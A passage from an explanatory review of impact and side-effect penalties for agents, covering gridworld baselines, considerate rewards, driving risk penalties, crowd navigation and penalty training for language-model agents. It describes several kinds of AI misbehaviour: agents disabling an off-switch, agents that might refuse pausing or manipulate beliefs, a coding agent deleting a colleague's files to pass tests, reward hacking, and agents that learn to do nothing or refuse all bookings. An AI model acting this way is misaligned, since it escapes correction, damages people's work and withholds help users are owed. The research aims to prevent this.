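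Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step the deviation lasts, and it saves the vase on the second of 20 steps. It loses 19 points if it leaves the vase safe, but it can avoid most of that loss by putting the vase back in danger straight away. In a hospital, this penalty could give a robot a reason to take away a patient's medicine after delivering it.

The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing on that step alone. The agent is penalised only once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. The comparison has to look ahead, because a vase the agent places on a belt is still intact one step later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated what would follow if the agent stopped acting from then on. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which estimates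 harm from imagined goals, uses the stepwise baseline for the same reasons and penalises only negative changes.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, though. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent at the wheel would therefore face no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a kitchen or an email account has no equivalent. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the designer specify a reference action or take one from an existing policy, then subtracts a weighted harm rate measured against it. In medicine, the reference for surgery might be a less invasive treatment.

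Turner and colleagues compared baselines in five small grids, each with one side effect to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- disabling an off-switch that would end the run
- saving a vase and then putting it back on the belt
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
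| None | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, no look-ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
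| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The off-switch test shows why the full version penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If the agent does nothing, the switch ends the run and the agent can no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals. Disabling the switch therefore increases its ability to pursue them, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that increase.

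These results are harder to get in a building than in a grid. The version that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its environment and looked nine steps ahead. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight penalty weights for each test and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, but the designer of a real robot has no such score.

### Beyond small grids

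Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld. Attainable utility needs only one estimate of future return for each auxiliary goal, so researchers have been able to use it in more complex environments.

SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, is a harder test. Cells live or die according to their neighbours, so an agent can disrupt a pattern just by walking past it, and the damage may spread for many steps. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that the earlier gridworlds had one immediate side effect per level, whereas SafeLife has many opportunities for damage. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) said that impact penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. About six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex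 Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility on four SafeLife tasks, using a single randomly generated auxiliary goal. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modestly more computation, although SafeLife is still a grid and has no people in it.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

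U(s, a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score for an action, qᵢ is overseer i's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. The weight λ rises after a violation and otherwise falls, by the same rule as the multiplier that enforces a cost limit. This penalty affects which action the agent takes and leaves its training unchanged.

One test of such a penalty used a text adventure game in which players can lie, steal and betray people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the action with the fewest violations.

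| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, violations fell by about two-fifths with no visible loss of reward. The small difference between the last two rewards means little, because there were only ten runs per setting. The method needs to learn after each step whether a violation occurred, and here separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that was playing, judged this. Overman and Bayati also say that a limit on the long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

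*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites relative reachability as a forerunner of its work on language models that use software tools. But its method trains on labelled examples of good and bad tool use and does not measure impact.

### Counting what other people lose

An agent that protects its own options can still harm people. Relative reachability and attainable utility would barely penalise the hospital robot for parking across the fire door, because it can drive away at any moment, but a porter with a trolley has to find another way round. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that these methods protect the agent's own futures.

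Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, made other people's prospects part of the reward. During a run, the agent receives its ordinary reward r₁ multiplied by a number α₁. On the last step, it also receives

γ × α₂ × F(s′)

where F(s′) measures how well others can expect to do in the state the agent leaves behind. The two multipliers are *caring coefficients*. An agent with α₂ at zero ignores everyone else, and one with α₁ at zero ignores its own task.

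The agent doesn't know exactly what others want, so it has a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). A value function gives the return that somebody can expect from each state. It might represent one person, a group, or one guess about a person. The researchers defined F in three ways and compared them in a grid where six agents took turns to play with a doll, and the first agent had to decide where to leave the doll.

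| Version | F(s′) | Where the first agent left the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Σ P(V) × V(s′) | As close as possible to most of the agents |
| Worst case | lowest V(s′) | Where the farthest agent had the shortest walk |
| No harm | Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Where it was at the start |

In the last version, s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses points for making others worse off but gains none for helping them. Moving the doll would have hurt one of the six, so the agent left it where it was.

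Suppose parking at the fire door saves the robot 1 point, and a porter who needs the door loses 5. With both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the robot moves under the expected-return version if the chance that a porter will need the door exceeds 20%. Under the worst-case version, it moves for any chance above zero, provided the blocked porter would be the worst off. Emergencies are harder for the expected-return version to handle. If people will need the door to escape on only one occasion in 10,000, the robot will not move for that reason alone unless the value functions assign a loss of more than 10,000 points to a blocked escape.

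In the main experiment, one agent prepares food in a kitchen and another cooks there afterwards. The researchers compared their expected-return version both with no added reward and with an earlier method by Krakovna and colleagues, which considers later tasks but assumes the first agent will do them itself. Each cell gives the extra steps for the first agent, then for the next one.

| Added reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
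|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| The agent's own later tasks | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The other agent's later tasks | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, an agent with no added reward leaves the fridge open and spoils the remaining food. The peanut and salt tasks depend on how the two agents differ. In the peanut task, the second agent is allergic to peanuts, so the first has to disinfect the kitchen instead of just wiping it, which takes an extra step. In the salt task, the first agent is tall, and when it considers only itself, it may put the salt on a shelf that the second can't easily reach. Both added rewards can also make the first agent helpful. In the cookies task, it switches on an oven that it doesn't need, which saves the second agent two steps.

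A higher caring coefficient isn't always better. In a workshop with a single key, a small coefficient was enough to make the first agent return the key, with little or no loss of its own reward. At higher values, the first agent also carried materials for the second, which lowered their average reward.

An agent that cares about one person can also burden another. In one test, the shortest path to an exit crossed a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever somebody walked through it. The agent walked around the garden when its reward multiplied the owner's losses by a coefficient of 1. When the coefficient was raised to 10, the agent gave up 50 points to build a fence, because keeping a third agent out was worth 10 × 20 = 200 points to it. The third agent then had to take the longer path.

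### Knowing what others want

In these experiments, the researchers told the agent what the others wanted, or gave it a few possibilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that if the probabilities are wrong, the agent may fail to accommodate people or may even harm them. The value functions also need similar scales, because if one nurse's ranges over hundreds of points and another's over ten, the robot will nearly always favour the first. Choosing caring coefficients to compensate for this is difficult, and somebody could deliberately set them to make the agent harm people.

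Another version needs less information because it considers only whether others can still start their own tasks. It adds α₂ multiplied by the share who can. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested it with an agent that had to leave a mail-room key in one of three places. Five others might need the key next, but most of them couldn't enter every room.

| α₂ | Others who could get the key |
|---|---|
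| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 25 | 100% |

The coefficient determines how many extra steps are worth taking. Going from 80% to 100% adds 0.2 × 25 = 5 points at the highest setting, enough to justify up to five extra steps, but only 1 point at the middle setting. The hospital could use this version if it knew which doors and equipment its staff need, even if it didn't know how much each person values them.

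The design may also lead an agent to avoid finishing if it expects a bad score at the end. The expected-return version provably avoids this problem if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and finishing is possible. Another limit is that the others follow fixed policies and act only after the agent has finished, whereas people in a hospital corridor are there at the same time as the robot.

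Another approach is meant to avoid guessing people's goals. *Empowerment* is how much a person's actions can affect what happens next, measured by the information the actions carry about later states. An assistant that increases a person's empowerment should help them whatever their goals are. But the measure can count control over things that nobody cares about, and it can miss a real loss. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase. The amount of control could stay the same even though the sushi is gone.

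*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how an assistant that empowers one person can take control away from another, and measures that loss by the fall in the second person's empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies the measure to language models, but uses it to rate the agents' own capabilities.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further and proposes agents designed solely to manage human power over the long term. After a gridworld experiment and an analysis of simple cases, the paper suggests that such agents might be safer than ones that maximise an ordinary reward. It also says they could manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused. The paper leaves open whether this would be undesirable, since the agents would do it only when they calculated that it increased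 total human power, but a patient who wanted the robot to stop would probably object.

So far, the published tests of these people-centred rewards have all used small simulated worlds. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, have since presented their approach as a way to respect people with different values, but on a real ward someone would also have to find out what those values are. *Model-Based Soft Maximization* calls for tests in large, safety-critical environments with real people.

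## What changes when people react to the agent?

People in a hospital corridor or on a street watch a moving machine, guess what it will do next and adjust their own behaviour. Even a penalty that measures the right danger can have unintended effects, because people respond to the caution it produces. These effects are easiest to see with self-driving cars and robots that move among pedestrians.

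### Penalties for risk as well as collisions

A common measure of risk on the road is *time to collision*, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres from a stopped lorry and approaching it at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the penalty grows as this time shrinks, the car can learn from every close approach without crashing.

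Time to collision misses some dangers. If a car follows two metres behind another at the same speed, the gap isn't closing, so its time to collision is infinite, but it will crash if the car in front brakes hard. Designers can also penalise short distances, though the right distance depends on speed because a faster car needs more room to stop.

In *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a simpler, flat penalty in a racing game. The car lost 600 points for hitting an obstacle, and they raised the penalty for risky driving, such as getting close to the edge of the track, from 1 point to 200. With a training method called PPO, the car left the track 5 times in 1,000 test runs, down from 721. With another method the number barely changed (771 to 769), and with a third the car never left the track under either reward.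 They also raised the reward for reaching new stretches of track and allowed longer training runs, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, used a penalty that varies with distance, speed and time to collision. They first calculate how much room a car needs behind another vehicle:

desired gap = distance covered while reacting + own braking distance − braking distance of the vehicle ahead

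The calculation assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the agent's car accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. With the paper's settings, a car approaching a stationary obstacle needs about 9.7 metres at 6 metres per second and 4.1 metres at 3 metres per second.

For a car following another, and leaving out sideways distance, the penalty is

1 / (1 + (gap / desired gap)⁴)⁴

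| Gap to the vehicle ahead | Penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Half the desired gap | 0.78 |
| The desired gap | 0.06 |
| One and a half times the desired gap | less than 0.001 |

Where two vehicles' paths cross, time to collision replaces the desired gap. The penalty is 0 at 7 seconds or more, 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. A second penalty uses distances that don't change with speed. Each penalty has a weight of one half, and the car is penalised only for the riskiest vehicle or obstacle nearby.

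The full reward function has these parts.

| Part of the reward | Points |
|---|---|
| Progress along the route | up to 1 per step, at full speed |
| Risk | down to −1 per step |
| Breaking a traffic rule | −1 per step |
| Driving style (keeping to the desired speed and the lane centre) | small penalties, with a weight of 1/4 |
| Comfort (smooth acceleration and steering) | small penalties, with a weight of 1/16 |
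| Reaching the goal | 50, or 25 if far from the lane centre |
| Collision | −25 at almost no speed, −50 at full speed |
| Leaving the road | −50 |

Knox and colleagues identified a fault where a car crashes into an obstacle because waiting behind it would lose more points. To avoid this, Abouelazm and colleagues don't penalise a car for running out of time. But a stationary car still loses at least 0.125 points a step for being below the desired speed. Without discounting, 200 steps of waiting lose as many points as a very slow crash, so the fault could return if a run allowed a wait that long.

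The researchers trained cars in the CARLA simulator to cross intersections without traffic lights. They compared the full reward with two reduced versions. The first covered only traffic rules and progress, and the second added driving style and comfort. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Reward | Collisions | Left the road | Average share of route completed |
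|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rules and progress | 42.5% | 23.2% | 57% |
| 0.5 | With style and comfort | 35.5% | 0.2% | 72% |
| 0.5 | With risk as well | 19.6% | 7.3% | 79% |
| 0.75 | Rules and progress | 55.6% | 17.7% | 49% |
| 0.75 | With style and comfort | 53.9% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 0.75 | With risk as well | 30.5% | 8.9% | 71% |
| 1.0 | Rules and progress | 61.9% | 16.7% | 43% |
| 1.0 | With style and comfort | 62.7% | 0.0% | 52% |
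| 1.0 | With risk as well | 38.8% | 12.8% | 63% |

Adding the risk penalty to the second version lowered the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points, or about two-fifths, and the cars also got further along their routes. However, the rate at which they left the road rose by an average of nearly 10 percentage points. Abouelazm and colleagues consider this a necessary trade-off for keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. The simulations had no pedestrians, but on a real street, a car that leaves the road to avoid another car may end up on the pavement.

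Even the best version crashed in about a fifth of runs at the lowest traffic density and in nearly two-fifths at the highest. The comparison also doesn't show whether this penalty works better than simpler ones, such as time to collision alone, because both alternatives were reduced versions of the same reward.

### The freezing robot

A penalty for coming close to people can stop a robot from moving if it expects nobody to make way. Suppose the hospital robot loses 2 points for each person it passes within a metre. Its trip through the busy corridor is worth 6 points before this penalty, and staying at the dock scores 0. If the robot assumes that people will keep walking as they are, it expects to lose 2 points for everyone in its way, so it stays at the dock when there are more than three. But most people step aside, and if nine in ten do, the average loss is only 0.2 points per person.

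| People in the way | Expected score if nobody steps aside | Expected score if nine in ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 4 | −2 | 5.2 |
| 10 | −14 | 4 |

With four people in the way, a robot that expects no cooperation stays at the dock, even though the trip would have earned 5.2 points on average. Lowering the penalty would make it leave the dock, but would also make it more willing to pass close to people who can't step aside. Correcting its prediction of how people will react gets it to make the trip without this side effect.

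*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem*, in which a crowd becomes so complex that the robot's planning program judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), argues that more accurate predictions of each person's path aren't enough to prevent this. If people are walking shoulder to shoulder, a robot that predicts their paths perfectly but ignores their reactions to it will find no gap, even if they would let it through.

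These robots planned their paths from predictions, but a robot trained with a reward function can have the same problem. If the people in its simulator never react to it, the robot will learn that crowds don't make way.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reported 488 runs in which a robot travelled six metres through the lunchtime crowd in a university cafeteria. Some versions of its planning program modelled how people and the robot would avoid each other, while another predicted each person's path separately. A run counted as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of somebody and neither was moving out of the way.

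| Planning program | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts where each person is heading but no cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Predicts cooperation only | 89 | 28% |
| Predicts cooperation and where people are heading | 108 | 19% |

The program that ignored cooperation often made the robot creep along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid collisions. Another program, which moved forward only when the way looked clear, was safe in every run but made no progress when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre.

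This evidence comes from real crowds, but only in one cafeteria. An operator walked close to the robot and probably influenced how people behaved. The programs that assumed people would cooperate consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder.

Later researchers combined similar ideas with reinforcement learning. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) uses a trained policy that accounts for coordination between the robot and people. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where a robot is likely to freeze or get in people's way, and steers it around that area. The paper reports over 80% less freezing in difficult situations, after tests in simulation and with real robots indoors.

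### People who step out in front of cautious cars

During one run in the cafeteria, a customer who was inspecting the robot noticed that it was turning on the spot to find a clear path. The customer moved round with it and stayed in its way. This was harmless fun, but people on a street could also take advantage of a car that always stops for them.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another. It compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The following table gives made-up scores for a pedestrian and a car in this game, with the pedestrian's score first.

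| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, 0 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If the car fails to stop with probability q, a pedestrian who crosses scores an average of

(1 − q) − 1,000q

Suppose a pedestrian scores 1 for crossing safely, 0 for waiting and −1,000 for being hit. Crossing is better than waiting only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 1,000. If one human driver in a hundred is too drunk or distracted to stop, crossing scores an average of −9.01, so the pedestrian waits. If a self-driving car always stops, crossing scores 1, so the pedestrian steps out. Raising the car's collision penalty from 100 to 10,000 makes no difference, because the car was already going to stop.

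In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball adds the condition that the car must have enough room to brake. Pedestrians who get used to stepping out may sometimes do so too late. Suppose pedestrians step in front of human-driven cars in 1 encounter out of 1,000, and the car hits them 1 time in 100 when they do. With self-driving cars, suppose they step out in half of encounters and the car hits them 1 time in 10,000. A self-driving car is then 100 times less likely to hit someone who steps out, but it hits pedestrians in 1 encounter out of 20,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for human drivers.

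Passengers would also have slower journeys. The Drive's *How Pedestrians Will Destroy the Autonomous Car* quotes Millard-Ball comparing such a trip to driving among "unaccompanied five-year-old children". According to UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, he thinks this disadvantage could slow adoption of self-driving cars, though he also sees neighbourhoods designed more for people on foot as a possible benefit.

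Millard-Ball's argument is a model of how people might behave, not a measurement from real streets. Pedestrians who step out also aren't necessarily exploiting the car. He notes that pedestrians now usually give way to cars even when they have the right of way, so some would be using a right they already had.

### When caution makes people less careful

*Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2023) models how people's behaviour changes over many encounters with cautious machines. In each encounter, the person and the machine can both act either conservatively or aggressively. People gradually switch to whichever behaviour has earned them more, but they ignore accident risk because accidents are too rare for them to judge from experience.

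The following scores and risks come from a simulated narrow road, with settings that represent a type of encounter common at a stop sign.

| Person | Machine | Person's score | Machine's score | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Conservative | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0.078% |
| Aggressive | Conservative | 96.8 | 17.9 | 0.109% |
| Conservative | Aggressive | 17.9 | 96.8 | 0.109% |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | −69.2 | −69.2 | 0.147% |

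*Deterministic worst-case safe control* means that the machine always acts conservatively, in case the person does something dangerous. Against such a machine, a person scores 96.8 by being aggressive and 65.5 by being conservative. The paper's first lemma states that if

- an aggressive person does better than a conservative one against a conservative machine, and
- a conservative person does better than an aggressive one against an aggressive machine,

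then the share of people who act conservatively falls towards zero when the machine is always conservative. In this example, accident risk rises from 0.078% when everyone is conservative to 0.109% when all the people are aggressive, an increase of two-fifths.

This doesn't make constant caution the wrong choice everywhere. Zhang and colleagues studied four types of encounter.

| Example | Risk if both are conservative | Risk if only one is | Is an always-conservative machine safest in the long run? |
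|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.078% | 0.109% | No |
| Narrow road with falling rocks | 0.147% | 0.134% | Yes |
| Lane change | 0.058% | 0.073% | No |
| High-speed lane change | 0.057% | 0.044% | Yes |

On the road with falling rocks, for example, two cautious drivers spend longer in danger while they work out who should go first.

The proposed remedy is for the machine to be aggressive often enough that caution pays for people. At the stop sign, people do better by being conservative if the machine is conservative in less than 73.6% of encounters, and better by being aggressive if it is conservative more often than that. The machine adjusts its behaviour around this threshold L:

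machine's conservative share = L − G × (target share of conservative people − current share)

G is a positive number that sets how strongly the machine responds. If people become less careful than the target, the machine becomes more aggressive until people benefit from being careful again. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their model, this gives the best total score within a chosen risk limit, among the outcomes where people's behaviour is stable.

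| Machine's policy at the stop sign | Accident risk | Person's average score | Machine's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always conservative | 0.109% | 96.8 | 17.9 |
| Proposed remedy | 0.086% | 52.9 | 73.8 |

The remedy lowers the risk by about a fifth and raises the combined score, but the person's own score falls by nearly half. To keep people alert, the machine must also act aggressively in about a quarter of encounters, which on the simulated road means ignoring the safe distance. A hospital would find it hard to justify a robot that drove at patients that often.

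A robot that always stopped for someone in its path, but otherwise took its turn, might get some of the same benefit at less risk. The model can't show whether this would work because it allows only two behaviours. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding intermediate ones.

Their results come from simulations, but they also cite experiments with people. In one, by Shirado and Christakis, people played a cooperation game that included software players. When the software always cooperated, people took advantage of it, and most eventually stopped cooperating. Pedestrians may be more careful than these players because they can be injured.

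The simulations also suggest that a short trial can be misleading. When 90% of people were conservative at the start, the always-conservative machine posed little risk at first but became more dangerous as people learned to exploit it. Designers should therefore test a new penalty with simulated people who learn from repeated encounters, and keep checking for accidents and near misses after real people have got used to the machine.

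### Whose comfort sets the penalty?

In Abouelazm and colleagues' reward function, comfort means a smooth ride for passengers. The reward has no term for how safe pedestrians feel, and the researchers leave rules about when to give way at crossings for other work to address. A car that passes a pedestrian smoothly but frighteningly close could still score well on comfort.

Another group of researchers tried to adjust a driving reward according to pedestrians' judgements. They had 124 students at the University of Warwick control a pedestrian on a screen while a simulated car drove towards its destination. The car's reward depended on its speed, its distance from the destination and how smoothly it steered. After each encounter, the students rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering from −3 to 3. The researchers had already trained cars on 125 versions of the reward function,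 which treated these three factors differently, and the ratings determined which car the students met next.

The median rating for position and steering rose from −1.33 to −0.66 over the first ten encounters but stopped improving in later rounds. Cars driven by a person scored much higher, with a median of 1.67 across all three ratings. Some of the improvement may have come from the students getting used to the simulated car, and the researchers had deliberately not trained the policies to completion. Still, a penalty on speed alone would miss the erratic swerving that earned cars poor ratings, while ratings for speed stayed near the middle of the scale.

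Pedestrians can also disagree about how close the robot should come. Suppose 90 hospital staff are happy for it to pass half a metre away, but 10 frail patients want it to stay two metres away. The average preference is 0.65 metres, much too close for the patients. A larger penalty for passing patients, or for passing anyone on their ward, would serve them better than one distance for the whole hospital, but the staff would have to accept slower deliveries there.

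How safe people feel can also differ from how safe they are. The students were in no physical danger, and they rated how the car drove without knowing its accident rate. If Zhang and colleagues' model is right, a car that reassures people could make them less careful around it. A designer who adjusts penalties to improve pedestrians' ratings therefore has to measure collisions and near misses too, because either could rise along with the ratings.

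## How are language-model agents trained to avoid risky actions?

Laboratories often train language-model agents on tasks whose results a program can check, such as repairing software so that it passes its tests. Suppose the hospital asks a coding agent to repair the program that schedules its robot's deliveries. The agent runs out of disk space, deletes a folder of an employee's unfinished work to make room, and then passes the tests. A reward based only on the tests gives this run the same score as one that passed without deleting the folder.

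In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) study rules that have little to do with whether the task succeeds. For example, an agent that phones companies for a customer should not call outside business hours or skip a bank's authentication steps. Breaking such a rule can raise the success rate because shortcuts save time, and rewarding the result then teaches the agent to break it. In the text-based gridworlds of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, agents likewise earned more reward without becoming safer.

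Li and Shi keep the reward for the result and add a penalty for each forbidden action. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes phone calls for customers, so the company has a commercial interest in the method. Under the two researchers' direction, a coding agent wrote the paper and ran the experiments, which used small models and simulated tasks rather than real calls.

### Comparing runs of the same task

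The method builds on *group-relative training*, which is now common for language-model agents. The model attempts the same task several times, and a grader gives each run a reward. A run's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the actions in a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

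Suppose four attempts to repair the scheduling program all pass the tests, but one deletes the colleague's folder. The table shows the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Run | Tests | Deletes the folder | Advantage, task reward only | Advantage with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | no | 0 | +0.25 |
| 2 | pass | yes | 0 | −0.75 |
| 3 | pass | no | 0 | +0.25 |
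| 4 | pass | no | 0 | +0.25 |

With the task reward alone, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all four attempts fail, which is common early in training on a hard task. Li and Shi express this through the variance of the rewards in a group:

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

Here O is the score for the result, Φ is the score for conduct during the run, and β is the weight on conduct. If every run succeeds or every run fails, the first and last terms are zero. The model can then learn only if the runs differ in conduct.

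Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, they are +0.58 and −1.73 in the group above whether the penalty is 1 point or 100. The size of the penalty still matters when some runs fail the tests. With a penalty of half a point, a run that passes the tests and deletes the folder scores 0.5, which is more than the 0 for a harmless failure. With a penalty of 2 points, it scores −1 and ranks below the failure.

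Designers could instead give partial credit for progress, but progress is often harder to check than misconduct. Li and Shi looked at 48 software-repair tasks and found that two-thirds had only one failing test, so there was no partial success to reward. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts and fixed none of the failing tests. A program can detect a destructive command much more easily, and an untrained model issues such commands in only some runs, so training has both kinds of run to compare.

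### Penalising one action instead of the whole run

If the deletion lowers the reward for the whole of run 2, training also discourages the useful repairs in that run. Li and Shi attach the penalty to the offending action alone. Their method works as follows:

1. Designers write rules that a program can check from the action and the situation just before it.
2. They give the model a few scripted examples of obeying the rules.
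3. The model attempts each task several times. For each forbidden action, the program subtracts λ points from the *tokens* (the pieces of text) that make up that action.
4. When an action meets a requirement, such as reading a file before changing it, the program adds β points to that action's tokens.
5. Training scales the conduct scores and the task rewards separately, so that rare penalties still count, and then combines them.
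6. Once the model obeys the rules reliably, the designers phase out the conduct scores.

In one set of file-handling tasks, the model needed twice as many runs to reach the target success rate when the same conduct scores were added to each run's total reward instead of to individual actions.

### The inaction trap

A penalty can teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose an agent early in training completes a task worth 1 point in 1 run out of 100, and breaks a rule in 1 run out of 5, losing 0.1 points each time. Its average score per run is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. Doing nothing scores 0, so training makes doing nothing more common. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*.

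Rewarding the right behaviour can make it worthwhile for the agent to work again. If the beginner agent reads a file before changing it in half of its runs and earns 0.05 points each time, its average score rises to 0.015.

In the clearest test of whether penalties can teach a model not to try, a 30-billion-parameter model had to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The researchers penalised each step that caused an error and gave no reward for completing a proof. Success fell to about zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid errors by not attempting a proof. When the researchers also rewarded good steps, the model recovered in one run and failed in the other two.

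This test was harsh because errors are a normal, harmless part of looking for a proof. A penalty for deleting other people's files would leave most of a coding agent's work unpenalised. But a designer who penalises something as common as a failed command may cause the same problem.

Li and Shi draw four rules from their experiments.

- **Penalise specific actions, not a lack of progress.** An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
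- **Keep the task reward as the main reason to act.** The penalty should affect how the agent does the job, not whether it does it.
- **Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.** Without the credit, the model learned the rules more slowly and less reliably.
- **Make the compliant action reachable and hard to fake.** A credit has no effect if the model never tries the behaviour, and it rewards the wrong thing if the model can satisfy the check without complying.

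A test with a protected file shows why the model needs examples. The model had to read an access list and request permission before writing to the file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but left the file unchanged. The untrained model never read the list, even when its instructions stated the rule, so it never earned the reward for doing so, and no reward scheme helped. After a single scripted demonstration, training raised the model's success rate to 100% on new tasks of the same kind.

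An agent can exploit credits in the same way that the hospital robot could collect its bonus repeatedly by driving in and out of the safe route. Li and Shi limit this danger by giving credit only for meeting a requirement that has not yet been met. But when they kept the conduct scores after the model had learned the rules, the model complied needlessly many times in its runs.

### What the penalty achieved

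The first experiments used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Models trained only on results broke the rules in nearly every run. With the full method, almost no runs had violations, and the models still completed most of their tasks. This held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Li and Shi ran a more realistic test in TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real but isolated computer. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a database. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, five times with each reward.

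| Average over five repetitions | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Share of tasks completed | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| Productive actions per run | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than four-fifths. The small difference in completed tasks could easily be due to chance, and the rise in productive actions shows that the model wasn't avoiding violations by doing nothing. But the model completed only about one task in ten under either reward. An agent that is close to finishing has more to gain from a destructive shortcut, and this test doesn't show whether the same penalty would deter it.

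The remaining 0.66 violations per run are also too many for real use. At that rate, as many as two in three runs could include a destructive command. The figure varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.63.

A software-repair test shows that a model can learn better habits without completing any tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model fixed essentially none of the faults it was given, so the task reward gave it nothing to learn from, and its behaviour stayed the same throughout training. With conduct scores, it still fixed nothing, but it ran more tests and made more edits, which is unsurprising because it earned credit for both. Better evidence of improved habits is that it almost stopped repeating failed commands and making untested edits, which carried penalties.

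### Rules that a program cannot check

Whether an action is harmful sometimes depends on what the user wants. In a simulated airline service desk, an agent has to decide which booking changes the airline allows and the customer has requested. Li and Shi first tried general rules, such as confirming before taking action. The agent soon learned to obey them by never taking the risky actions, so it changed no bookings.

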